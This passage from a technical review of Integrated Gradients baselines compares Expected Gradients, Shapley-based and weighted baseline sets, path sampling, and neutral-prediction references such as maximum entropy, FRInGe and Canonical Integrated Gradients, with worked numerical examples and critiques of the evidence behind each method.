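EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σⱼ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) × ∂F(x′⁽ʲ⁾ + αⱼ(x − x′⁽ʲ⁾))/∂xᵢ, with j running from 1 to k

Running Integrated Gradients for 200 baselines with 50 steps each would take 10,000 gradient evaluations. The merged formula can use the same baselines with 200 evaluations, but its estimate will be noisier.

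Erion and colleagues wanted to use attributions during training to penalise a network for undesirable ones, such as very different attributions for related genes. Computing the 20 to 300 gradients that ordinary Integrated Gradients requires would have made every training step too slow. With Expected Gradients, a single sample per training example was enough because the errors averaged out over many steps.

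Explaining a single prediction takes more samples, because no later steps average out the errors. Erion and colleagues drew 100 for their attribution maps. *XU-RS* (2026) applies the method to language models on MedQA, a set of medical questions. For one model it uses 512 samples from 256 reference prompts, or about two positions per prompt. For another it averages three runs, each with 1,024 samples and its own 1,024 prompts.

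The attributions still satisfy a form of completeness. They add up to F(x) minus the average output over the reference distribution, instead of F(x) minus the output at one baseline.

### What averaging fixes, and what it costs

With a single fixed baseline, any pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution. Averaging over baselines sampled from the training photographs removes this problem. Most of those photographs are not black at the position of a given black pixel, so the pixel can receive attribution from most of the sampled baselines.

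Positive and negative attributions can still cancel when averaged over baselines. In the product example F = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives the attributions 3 and 3, while the baseline (4, 0) gives −3 and 9. If the reference distribution contains these two baselines with equal probability, the first feature has an average attribution of 0 and the second has 6, although the first feature mattered in both comparisons.

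For a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives feature i an attribution of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient and x′ᵢ is its baseline value. Expected Gradients averages this attribution over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, which gives the same result as using the distribution's mean as a single baseline. A feature at its mean therefore gets an attribution of zero. If the reference distribution is a Gaussian centred on the input, every feature gets zero, however large its coefficient, unless truncation shifts the mean.

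Averaging over baselines slows convergence. Take a linear model with one feature, F = x, the input 5, and the baselines 0 and 8 with equal probability. For either baseline alone, Integrated Gradients gives the exact answer after one step, which is 5 for the first and −3 for the second. The correct average is 1, but an estimate from 100 randomly sampled baselines still has a standard error of 0.4, and halving that error takes four times as many samples. With a single baseline and a smooth path, doubling the number of evenly spaced points roughly halves the error. Large numbers of features cause further sampling problems. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports the slower convergence on photographs and describes the choice between faster convergence and avoiding colour-blindness as subjective.

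The evidence that Expected Gradients gives better attributions is limited. Erion and colleagues compared it with Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients did better on 17, but mostly by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667. They report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, calculated as if the 18 scores were independent trials, although all the scores come from the same methods and the same kind of data. In the ablation tests on photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the training distribution was among the better references, along with uniform noise.

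### A choice of distribution instead of a choice of point

Erion and colleagues present Expected Gradients as eliminating a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the user must choose. About seven months later, three of them, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, asked in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* whether the method had simply postponed the problem, since the user must now choose a distribution instead of a baseline.

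They propose using the training data as the baseline. Supervised learning already assumes that training examples and future inputs come from the same distribution, so using that distribution to represent missing values adds no new assumption. This is a good argument when the training data are a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive. But it gives no basis for choosing between all of the data and only a part, such as the background events in the collider study. In that study, changing the weights of the ten processes was enough to move the jet masses out of the top five.

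Two distributions can also give different results when every feature has the same range and the same average in both. Sundararajan and Najmi use F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show this for a method based on the Shapley value, and the same thing happens with Expected Gradients. Suppose that in the data the two features are always equal, so that (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. Someone who draws the features independently will also get (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data:

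| Reference | Average output | Attribution of each feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) or (1, 1), equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All four combinations, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| The feature mean, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Noise baselines are also unlike anything the network has seen, because they draw every pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in real photographs are usually similar. This independence may even make the maps look better. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests this is one reason SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, produces smooth maps. Once noise has broken the link between neighbouring pixels, the network can no longer rely on one pixel to represent its neighbours. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor* reports that averaging over several noise images also gives cleaner maps,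 but each of those images is still unlike a real photograph.

Sometimes a single baseline is the right choice. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with the forecasts banks run for stress tests and loan-loss accounting, where an analyst wants to know why this run differs from the previous one. If the reference distribution contains only the previous run's input, Expected Gradients becomes a random estimate of ordinary Integrated Gradients and explains exactly that difference. A broader distribution instead explains the difference from an average forecast. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend random baselines when no single baseline is compelling.

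### Three ways to change the average

*FRInGe* (2026) groups the responses to arbitrary baselines into averaging over them, constructing sets of them and weighting candidates. Other researchers define the baseline by the model's output. Among the methods that start from inputs, Liu and colleagues construct a set, Tran and colleagues weight one, and Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, sample from the straight-line path itself. All three methods still leave some choices to the user:

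| Method | Baselines | How it combines them | What the user still chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected Gradients | Draws from a reference distribution | Equal weights | The distribution |
| Shapley-based sets | Mixtures of the input and a default input | Equal weights | The default input and the size of the patches |
| Weighted Integrated Gradients | A fixed set of images | More weight if masking few pixels halves the output | The set and the colour of the mask |
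| Path-sampled Integrated Gradients | Points between a starting baseline and the input | Weights that follow from the sampling density | The starting baseline and the density |

#### Shapley-based baseline sets

Liu and colleagues argue that a single baseline is not enough. They suggest that when a function has several zeros, picking any one of them as the baseline might bias the attributions. This can happen with functions of two or more features, as the product example showed. It can't happen with one of their own examples, x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which equals 0 at x = 1, 2 and 3. That function has only one feature, so completeness gives the feature the whole of F(x) whichever zero is the baseline.

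Liu and colleagues' remedy imitates the Shapley value, which considers every combination of present and absent features. Each baseline copies some features from the input and takes the rest from a default input, such as all zeros. Integrated Gradients then assigns no credit to the copied features and divides the difference in output between the input and the baseline among the others. Photographs have far too many pixels to try every combination, so the method copies whole patches, such as squares of 80 by 80 pixels.

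The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each possible number of copied features, and the proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that the sampling does too. But their general algorithm, as printed, draws each number in proportion to the weight of a single combination of that size. With 12 features, about 89% of the baselines would therefore copy either no features or all but one.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea in GridWorld, a small maze in which they could compute exact Shapley values for 12 and 20 features. Their baselines reproduced the order of those values better than zero, mean or randomly chosen baselines. On 500 photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest using their baselines had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest using zero or mean baselines. They still conclude that their method explains images better, partly because its maps looked more sensible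 to them.

The GridWorld result matters only to someone who wants Shapley values. Liu and colleagues call the straight-line path a "shortcut" that may make attributions inaccurate, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a reason to doubt this description. If we split each feature's move from baseline to input into many tiny steps and treat each step as a separate feature, then for a smooth function each feature's total Shapley value approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution as the steps shrink. Integrated Gradients is therefore a different extension of the Shapley value to continuous features rather than a rough estimate of it, and the two can differ without either being wrong. For F = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

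#### Weighted Integrated Gradients

Tran and colleagues object that Expected Gradients treats all baselines as equally informative. For each photograph, they compute Integrated Gradients with six baselines: black, white, the median colour, the average corner colour and two images of random noise. For each baseline, they then count how many of the highest-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the network's output. Each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count. With only two baselines and counts of 100 and 300, the weights would be ¾ and ¼. The weighted attributions add up to F(x) minus the weighted average output of the baselines.

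Tran and colleagues compared the weighted average with an equally weighted one on seven image networks. They measured how quickly the output falls as the top-ranked pixels are masked, and the weights improved this measure by 27% on average and 36% at most. The overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the outline of the object improved by 12% on average. One image took 3.45 seconds instead of 0.60 because weighting requires extra runs of the network. The weighted average also beat the equally weighted one on every network when the threshold was 30% or 70% instead of 50%.

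The masking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method chooses its weights by nearly the same test. A baseline gets a high weight if masking its top pixels quickly lowers the output, and the evaluation rewards attributions for the same effect. The overlap measure is more independent, but it checks whether the map highlights the object, and a network may well rely on the background. The comparison is also weak evidence about Expected Gradients in its usual form, because the equally weighted average used the same six artificial images instead of photographs from the training data.

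Masking adds another hidden baseline, because the masked pixels need a replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when a test on a linear model replaces pixels with zeros, any method that ranks the pixels differently from gradient times input scores lower. Choosing weights by masking can therefore favour baselines that suit the replacement value.

#### Path-sampled Integrated Gradients

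Kamalov and colleagues draw their baselines from the straight line between a starting baseline x′ and the input x. Each has the form x′ + s(x − x′), where s is a random number between 0 and 1. The method is therefore a special case of Expected Gradients in which the reference distribution lies entirely on that line.

The restriction allows a simplification. A baseline at position s leaves only the part of the path from s to 1, so the gradient at position α counts only for baselines with s ≤ α. Let G(α) be the probability that s ≤ α. Averaging over s gives

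PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This is the Integrated Gradients formula with a weight inside the integral. If s is uniform, the weight is α, so gradients near the input count most. A sum over m evenly spaced points can now replace random sampling. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, and it takes no more computation than ordinary Integrated Gradients.

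Kamalov and colleagues also report that uniform sampling cuts the variance of an attribution to a third if independent random errors disturb the gradient at every point of the path. They confirmed this in 1,000 simulated trials for each of three functions of three variables, with variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. They ran no tests on a trained network.

Much of this gain comes from making the attributions smaller. In a linear model the average weight is ½, which halves every attribution. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its earlier value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution. The attributions also now add up to F(x) minus the average output along the path, instead of F(x) − F(x′).

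The weights can also shrink the gradients that explain a prediction. For example, the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises only on the first half of the path from 0 to 2. Weighting reduces its attribution from 1 to 0.25. The same can happen with image networks, whose scores rise mainly near the start of the path, where the image is still faint. The formula also keeps the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel still gets zero attribution if the starting baseline is black.

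## Can the model's own neutral prediction define the baseline?

For the baselines described so far, the user picks an input that seems empty or typical, such as a black image, a noise sample or an ordinary particle collision, and accepts whatever the model outputs for it. Some researchers instead start by choosing a neutral prediction, an output that would express no information about the case, and then look for inputs that produce it. Sundararajan and colleagues' advice that the baseline should score near zero is similar, but they used the score only to check an input that the developer had chosen on other grounds.

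A user who starts from the model's output has to decide which output counts as neutral, and which of the many inputs that produce it should serve as baselines. Choosing a neutral output looks easier than choosing a neutral input, because a model with thousands of features may have only one or two outputs.

### Four definitions of neutral

Besides a score near zero, researchers have proposed three definitions of a neutral prediction. Morasso and colleagues place the baseline on the decision boundary, where a classifier scores two classes equally. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, looks for the input whose output probabilities p₁, p₂, … have the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes and peaks when they are all equal. *FRInGe* uses the same definition. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated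 Gradients*, uses the average outcome in the data, which is the mean for a regression and the share of each class for a classifier. This is the best prediction if every case must get the same one.

The definitions agree for some models and disagree for others:

| Neutral prediction | Model for a disease that 1% of people have | Photo classifier with 1,000 equally common classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
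| Probability near zero | Close to 0% | Close to 0% for the explained class |
| Decision boundary | 50% | A tie between the two leading classes |
| Maximum entropy | 50% | 0.1% for every class |
| Average outcome | 1% | 0.1% for every class |

For the photo classifier, a probability of 0.1% for every class satisfies all four definitions. Tan and *FRInGe* tested on image collections with roughly equal numbers of pictures per class, where the choice between maximum entropy and the average outcome hardly matters.

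Entropy measures how uncertain the output is, which is different from how little information the input provides. The difference matters a great deal for the rare disease. A prediction of 1% has an entropy of only 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, so it is almost certain by Tan's measure. But 1% is also what a model should predict when it has no information about the patient. To reach 50%, a well-calibrated model needs evidence strong enough to multiply the odds of disease by 99.

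### A patient with a 20% risk

Suppose the disease model gives one patient a 20% probability. With two classes, the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm, so the patient's logit is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The logit of 50% is 0 and the logit of 1% is −4.60. By completeness, the attributions sum to the following totals:

- With a neutral prediction of 50%: −1.39 − 0 = −1.39
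- With a neutral prediction of 1%: −1.39 − (−4.60) = +3.21

On balance, the patient's features lower the prediction relative to the 50% reference but raise it relative to the 1% reference.

The attribution for a single feature can also change sign, as in the earlier linear example. If the model relied only on one laboratory value, and that value was raised in this patient, it would get the whole total, either +3.21 or −1.39 depending on the baseline. A doctor who didn't know the baseline might read the negative figure as evidence against the disease.

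Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions, a distinction Hentschel (2026) draws in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, a companion paper about Shapley values. The decision boundary suits the question of why the model classified a case as positive rather than negative, while the average outcome suits the question of why the prediction differs from the usual one. A third question may need another reference. For example, if a clinic orders a biopsy for everyone whose predicted probability is above 10%, the relevant logit is −2.20 and the attributions sum to +0.81.

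A probability "near zero" is too vague to serve as a reference for logits. The attributions total +5.52 for a baseline with a probability of 0.1% and +7.82 for one with 0.01%, although both baselines would pass the 2017 paper's check.

Hentschel calls the average outcome "canonical" because every other reference requires extra information, such as a decision threshold or subgroup membership. That makes the average a reasonable default when nobody has asked a more specific question, but not necessarily the right reference for the clinic's decision about biopsies.

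### The maximum entropy baseline

Tan's method is the oldest of the four discussed here. Tan argues that a black image may carry no information for a person, but it carries a lot for a model trained to tell black images from white ones. The baseline should therefore be uninformative to the model, and Tan finds it in three steps:

1. Take a starting image and compute the model's output probabilities and their entropy.
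2. Change the pixels by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the entropy.
3. Stop when the entropy no longer rises, and use the result as the baseline for every image and every class.

If someone adds the same constant to every pixel and adjusts the network to match, the maximum entropy baseline shifts by that constant too, while an all-zeros baseline stays the same.

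Tan first tested a simpler version, in which all features share one value, on artificial tables where only some features determined the label. A good explanation should credit only those features. Tan trained small networks that classified every example correctly, then ran Integrated Gradients with 100 steps from each possible baseline value. The best explanation came from a value close to the one with the highest entropy.

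Nobody knows the correct attributions for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, in their place. For two networks, the baseline that best matched the vote was almost the same as the one where the network's entropy peaked. For two others, whose entropy peaked well away from zero, the best baseline was also away from zero in the same direction, but the match was less close. Tan concludes that an all-zeros baseline often works because the entropy of many networks peaks near zero.

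Tan then compared full images in an ablation test. The test replaces pixels that have positive attributions and measures how much information this removes, judged by the entropy of the output. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

| Baseline | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum entropy | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
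| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| All zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blurred input | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Random attributions | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

The full maximum entropy baseline scores clearly higher than the alternatives only on the fully connected network. On the convolutional network, it scores below the all-zeros and blurred-input baselines. On ResNet18, which classifies small colour photographs, it scores slightly below Gaussian noise. The test is also likely to favour Tan's method, because the test replaces ablated pixels with values from the maximum entropy baseline and scores the result by entropy.

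A more basic problem is that many images can have the same high entropy, and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it reaches. Tan argues that optimising the trained network's output accounts for how pixels depend on each other, because the network has learned the data distribution. But a network also gives outputs for images unlike any it was trained on, and Tan's formula doesn't exclude them.

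### Informed Baseline Search

Morasso and colleagues want the sign of an attribution to show which class a feature favours. They argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, so they look for baselines there. Their method, Informed Baseline Search, first uses an iterative search to collect a sample of points on the boundary. Then, for each input to be explained, it selects the boundary point that best meets a fixed criterion designed to make the signs unambiguous.

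The second stage is necessary because boundary points can still divide the same total differently, as the four baselines in the product example did.

When each input has its own baseline, two patients' attributions are relative to different reference patients. A feature can therefore have a larger attribution for one patient without being more unusual or more important in that case.

Morasso and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data with few features. They found that its boundary was consistent with the results of two existing tools, SplineCAM and DeepView. SplineCAM computes the boundary exactly, but only in two dimensions, and DeepView projects the data onto a two-dimensional map. The comparison is evidence that the search works on small problems, but how well it covers the boundary of a network with thousands of features is untested.

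The idea is also hard to extend to many classes, because each pair of classes has its own boundary. Hentschel points out that explaining why an image is a 5 rather than a 9 requires different reference points from explaining why it is a 5 rather than a 4. The decision boundary is therefore a good choice for a user with a particular alternative in mind, but it does not fully define the baseline when the user has none.

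### FRInGe: a reference among output distributions

FRInGe, short for Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients, starts without any baseline image. Its reference is a probability distribution over the classes, normally the uniform one. The method then changes the image being explained until the network's output approaches that distribution:

1. Compute the network's output probabilities for the image.
2. Draw a path from these probabilities to equal probabilities. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities have squares that sum to 1, so every distribution corresponds to a point on a sphere. The path follows the shortest arc between two such points, which is the shortest path in the Fisher–Rao geometry of probability distributions.
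3. Mark evenly spaced waypoints along the arc.
4. Change the image in small steps so that its output follows the waypoints. Limits on each step keep the output and the image from changing too much at once, and two further terms favour smooth changes to the image.
5. At each step, multiply the change in each pixel by the average gradient of the explained class's logit. Add up the products, then reverse their sign so that the attributions run from the final image to the original.

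With two classes, the midpoint of the arc between probabilities of 100% and 50% is a probability of about 85%, compared with 75% on a straight line.

The image reached in the last step is still a baseline in effect, since the attributions approximately add up to the original image's logit minus the final image's logit. This holds even if the final output isn't uniform, and often it isn't. *FRInGe* measures how far the output is from uniform using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the network ResNet-50, the average divergence was 2.4 even without the limit on changes to the image, which corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among about 88 of the 1,000 classes. For ResNet-18 it was 0.15, equivalent to about 860 classes. The limit usually leaves the output even farther from uniform, but makes the attributions add up more accurately.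 Even with the limit, the sum for ResNet-50 was off by 42% of the logit difference it should have matched.

#### Test results

*FRInGe* compares the method with ten others on 1,001 photographs and six image networks. The method does best on MAS-Insertion, a test that starts from a blurred photograph and restores the pixels in order of their attribution. A method scores well if the network's confidence returns quickly and in proportion to the attribution restored so far. On this test, FRInGe beat all ten methods on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, for instance, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.423 for Expected Gradients.

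On a simpler insertion test that uses only the order of the pixels, FRInGe scored 0.492 on ResNet-18, worse than Blur Integrated Gradients at 0.563. Blur Integrated Gradients follows a path of progressively blurred images, so the blurring in the test may favour it. FRInGe's settings were also tuned on some of the test photographs.

FRInGe's high scores may have little to do with its neutral reference, a uniform output. *FRInGe* also reports results without the two terms that favour smooth images. Without them, the method still moves towards a uniform output along the same kind of arc, but its MAS-Insertion score on ResNet-18 drops to 0.399. This version scored below ordinary Integrated Gradients on five of the six networks. The two versions also use different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

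The example images suggest why smoothing helps. In one test on ResNet-18, a basic version of the method raised the output's entropy substantially while the image stayed visually close to the original, as happened with the disturbed photograph of a microscope. But the smoothness terms bring back an assumption about what an image without information should look like, and the method was meant to avoid such assumptions.

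FRInGe is also slow. On an Nvidia H100 data-centre graphics processor, it took between 44 and 319 seconds per image, 5 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. A faster variant, FRInGe-B, considers only the explained class and groups all the others together. In a trial on 64 photographs with reduced settings, FRInGe-B took a median of 0.6 seconds, compared with 6.5 for the full method. However, its attributions missed the required total by an average of 48%, compared with 5.5% for the full method. Its reference also controls only the explained class's probability, so the network may still be confident of some other class when that probability reaches 0.1%.

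For the disease model, a uniform reference means a prediction of 50%. *FRInGe* allows other references, such as a tie between two chosen classes, so a user could use the 1% average instead. The user decides which output is neutral, and the method finds an input for it.

### Canonical Integrated Gradients

Hentschel avoids constructing an input at all. Canonical Integrated Gradients uses real examples from the training data whose predictions are close to the average outcome. If f is the model and f₀ the neutral prediction, the attributions for an input x are

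A(x) = E[IG(X₀, x) | f(X₀) = f₀]

Here X₀ is a random input from the data distribution, and IG(X₀, x) is the list of Integrated Gradients attributions for x with X₀ as the baseline. The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula averages only over inputs whose prediction is neutral. By completeness, the averaged attributions sum to f(x) − f₀.

In a finite dataset, hardly any example has a prediction of exactly f₀. The method therefore gives more weight to examples that come closer:

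1. For each training example xᵢ, compute the gap rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f₀.
2. Give the example a weight proportional to exp(−½(rᵢ/τ)²), where τ is a chosen width. An example with a gap of τ gets 61% of the weight of an exactly neutral one. With a gap of 2τ it gets 14%, and with 3τ about 1%.
3. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average gap is exactly zero and no weight is negative.
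4. Run Integrated Gradients from each example that has weight, and take the weighted average of the results.

Hentschel sets τ to a low percentile of the absolute gaps, such as the fifth. If the predictions all lie above f₀ or all lie below it, no weights can make their average neutral. Hentschel treats this as a warning about the model or the data and recommends against forcing a baseline.

#### Wrong totals and wrong splits

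Hentschel's main argument against other baselines uses the model f(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where the features are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input, (0, 0), is 1 because of the squared term. Someone who uses the average input as a baseline therefore explains f(x) − 1 instead of f(x) − 2, and more data won't correct the error.

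Expected Gradients averages over all the data, so its attributions sum to f(x) − 2, as Hentschel requires. It can still divide that total differently from Canonical Integrated Gradients. In this model each feature's attribution is its own term at the input minus the average of that term over the baselines. For the input (3, 0), where the output is 4, different references give:

| Reference | Average output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
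| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average input, (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neutral point (−0.41, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral point (1.62, 1.62) | 2 | 3.62 | −1.62 | 2 |
| All data (Expected Gradients) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Near-neutral data (Canonical Integrated Gradients) | 2 | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

The two neutral points show why Hentschel prefers a distribution to a single point. Both have exactly the neutral output, but whether x₂ appears to matter depends on which one is the baseline. The point (1.62, 1.62) has few real examples near it. It is the kind of baseline that Izzo and colleagues proposed in 2021, found by moving all features together through their ranges until the output is neutral.

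Whether Expected Gradients gets the split wrong depends on what the user wants to know. Hentschel defines the correct answer as the average over neutral inputs, so any method that averages over other inputs is biased by definition. Under that definition, x₂ in the example gets −0.44 even though it has its average value of 0, because inputs with a neutral prediction tend to have a higher x₂ than the rest of the data. When x₁ is near 0, for instance, x₂ has to be near 1 for the output to be 2. A user who expects an average value to get no credit in such a simple model may reasonably prefer Expected Gradients.

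Canonical Integrated Gradients has the practical advantage of needing fewer baselines than Expected Gradients for a stable average, because its baselines differ less in the ways that affect the attributions. In this example, the variance of the attributions from single baselines is 3.8 times as high with Expected Gradients, so it would need 3.8 times as many baselines for the same precision.

#### Two versions of the average

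For classifiers, Hentschel's two papers define the average outcome differently. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* averages the output probabilities and then converts the result to logits. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* averages the logits themselves. The results can differ greatly when outcomes are rare.

Suppose the disease model gives 90% of people a probability of 0.1% and the other 10% a probability of 9.1%. The average probability is 1%, with a logit of −4.60. The average logit is −6.45, which corresponds to a probability of 0.16%. For the patient with a 20% risk, the attributions sum to 3.21 with the average probability as the reference and to 5.06 with the average logit. Expected Gradients on the logit scale always uses the average logit, so by the definition in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, its attributions have the wrong total for this classifier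 and may also be divided wrongly among the features.

Nobody in this population has the neutral prediction of 1%. The weights can still make the average gap zero, but only by giving each group about half the total weight, because the groups' logits lie almost equally far below and above −4.60. The reference population's mix of high-risk and low-risk people then differs sharply from the clinic's.

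#### Results on real data

Hentschel tested the method on house prices in Ames, Iowa, using 2,930 sales and about 290 features after preprocessing. A neural network predicted the logarithm of the price. The neutral prediction was 12.014, or about $165,000, but the network predicted only 11.948, or about $154,500, for the house with average features. Explanations that used the average house as the baseline therefore measured differences from a price about 6% too low. Expected Gradients came much closer to the neutral prediction, with an average of 12.002.

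Averaged over all houses, Canonical Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients gave nearly the same feature importances (correlation 0.996). For individual houses, the most important feature under Canonical Integrated Gradients differed from the one under the other baselines in 17–20% of cases. Canonical Integrated Gradients took 1.5 seconds to explain 1,000 houses with 123 baselines, while Expected Gradients took 18.7 seconds with 1,000 baselines.

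The other test used 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels, and a network that classified 98.1% of the test images correctly. The overall rankings again agreed closely. Those from Canonical Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.989 with those from Expected Gradients and 0.754 with those from a black baseline. But the two averaging methods chose the same most important pixel in only 55% of the images.

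These experiments show that the method is practical and that the choice of reference affects individual explanations even when overall rankings barely change. Hentschel compared the methods' agreement, speed and variability but ran no ablation tests, so the results don't show that this method's attributions describe the network better.

### Does the method stay simple when there are many classes?

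Hentschel argues that the method avoids the difficulty of modelling thousands of features because it only has to find examples with a particular output. For a regression or a two-class model, that output is a single number. But with C classes, all the logits must be close to their neutral values, which amounts to C − 1 separate conditions because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

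The cost rises quickly with the number of conditions, q. From the error rates that Hentschel gives, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(q+4)) as the number of examples n grows, if the user chooses the best width τ each time. Halving the error then requires 2^((q+4)/2) times as many examples:

| Model | Conditions | Examples needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression or two classes | 1 | 5.7 times as many |
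| 10 classes | 9 | About 90 times as many |
| 100 classes | 99 | About 3 × 10¹⁵ times as many |

For the usual photo classifiers, which have 1,000 classes, the factor is about 10¹⁵¹. These rates assume that the logits vary freely in every direction, but the logits of similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, often rise and fall together. This makes the problem easier than the table indicates. Hentschel acknowledges that the weights become less selective as the number of outputs grows. According to the companion paper, models with very many classes may need regularisation or fewer output dimensions.

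The digit experiment already shows signs of this with ten classes. Hentschel reports an effective number of baselines, which is low when a few examples have most of the weight. It was 8% of the training examples for the house-price model and 9% of the sample for the model with the squared term, both of which have a single output. For the digits it was 27%, so the weights were much less concentrated. The reduction in variance compared with Expected Gradients also shrank, from a factor of 3.8 to a median factor of 1.08.

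Accurate classifiers make the problem worse. The neutral output for the digits is a probability of about 10% for each class, but the network was confident about most images, typically giving the correct digit a probability of about 94%. With so few near-neutral images available, the weighted average may be neutral because images confidently classified as 3s offset those confidently classified as 7s. Such a reference set would satisfy the formula's requirement on the total, although hardly any image in it would be neutral. In the companion paper, Hentschel selected 100 digit images with outputs close to neutral, and their average output was still 0.16 standardised units from the neutral value, compared with 0.27 for 100 random images.

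A user who wants to explain only one class could look for images in which that class has its average logit, without constraining the other classes. This would reduce the problem to a single number, as FRInGe-B does by grouping the other classes together. But each class would then have its own reference images. With a common reference set, a pixel's attributions sum to zero across classes once the mean logit across classes has been subtracted from each logit, so evidence for a 5 must count against some other digit. Separate reference sets lose that property, and their images could still be confident examples of other classes.

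## Why is a good baseline harder to find when the data have many dimensions?

Having many inputs causes different problems from having many outputs, which makes neutral examples scarce. Many image classifiers, for example, take colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the number of input features is d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

### Too many inputs give the same output

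Requiring a particular output f₀ at the baseline gives one equation, F(x′) = f₀, in d unknowns. Wherever the gradient isn't zero, the solutions form a surface with d − 1 dimensions. For two features this surface is a curve, but for a photograph with 150,528 input values it has 150,527 dimensions. Requiring equal probabilities for 1,000 classes gives 999 conditions, which still leave 149,529 dimensions.

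In the product example, neutral baselines gave contradictory attributions with only two features. In a linear model with no zero coefficients, neutral baselines can produce every possible division of the output among the features. Let F(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and let the neutral output be 0. For any numbers a₁, …, a_d that add up to F(x), the baseline with x′ᵢ = xᵢ − aᵢ/wᵢ has output F(x) − Σ aᵢ = 0, so it is neutral, and it gives feature i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = aᵢ. Limits on the features' values rule out the most extreme divisions but leave many others.

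Some neutral baselines are almost identical to the input. Suppose a linear model takes colour values from 0 to 1, gives each a coefficient of 0.01 or −0.01, and outputs 10 for a photograph. Shifting every value by 0.0066 in the direction that lowers the output brings the output to about 0. That shift is less than two of the 256 intensity levels, so nobody would notice it. With only 10 features, the same shift would lower the output by less than 0.001. The attributions from this baseline are useless, because every colour value gets the same 0.000066 whatever the photograph shows. Real networks aren't linear, but the basic version of the method in *FRInGe* had a similar problem.

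### The average input is not a typical input

A user might instead choose the average input as the baseline, regardless of the model's output for it. The simplest statistical model of high-dimensional data has d independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A sample's squared distance from the mean is then a sum of d terms that each average 1, so a typical sample lies about √d from the mean. For d = 150,528, this distance is about 388, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so practically all samples lie in a thin shell around the mean. The mean has the highest probability density of any point, but the region around it has so little volume that samples almost never land there.

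The straight-line path leaves the shell too, even if the baseline is a real sample. Each feature of the midpoint between two independent samples is an average of two values, so its variance is ½ and the midpoint lies about √(d/2) from the mean:

| Point | Distance from the mean |
| --- | --- |
| A sample | 388 |
| A blend of 90% one sample and 10% another | 351 |
| The midpoint between two samples | 274 |
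| The mean | 0 |

The midpoint is about 160 standard deviations inside the shell. Halfway along each path in Expected Gradients, the network receives something like a double exposure of the baseline and the input. The method therefore still produces off-distribution inputs, even though its baselines are real photographs.

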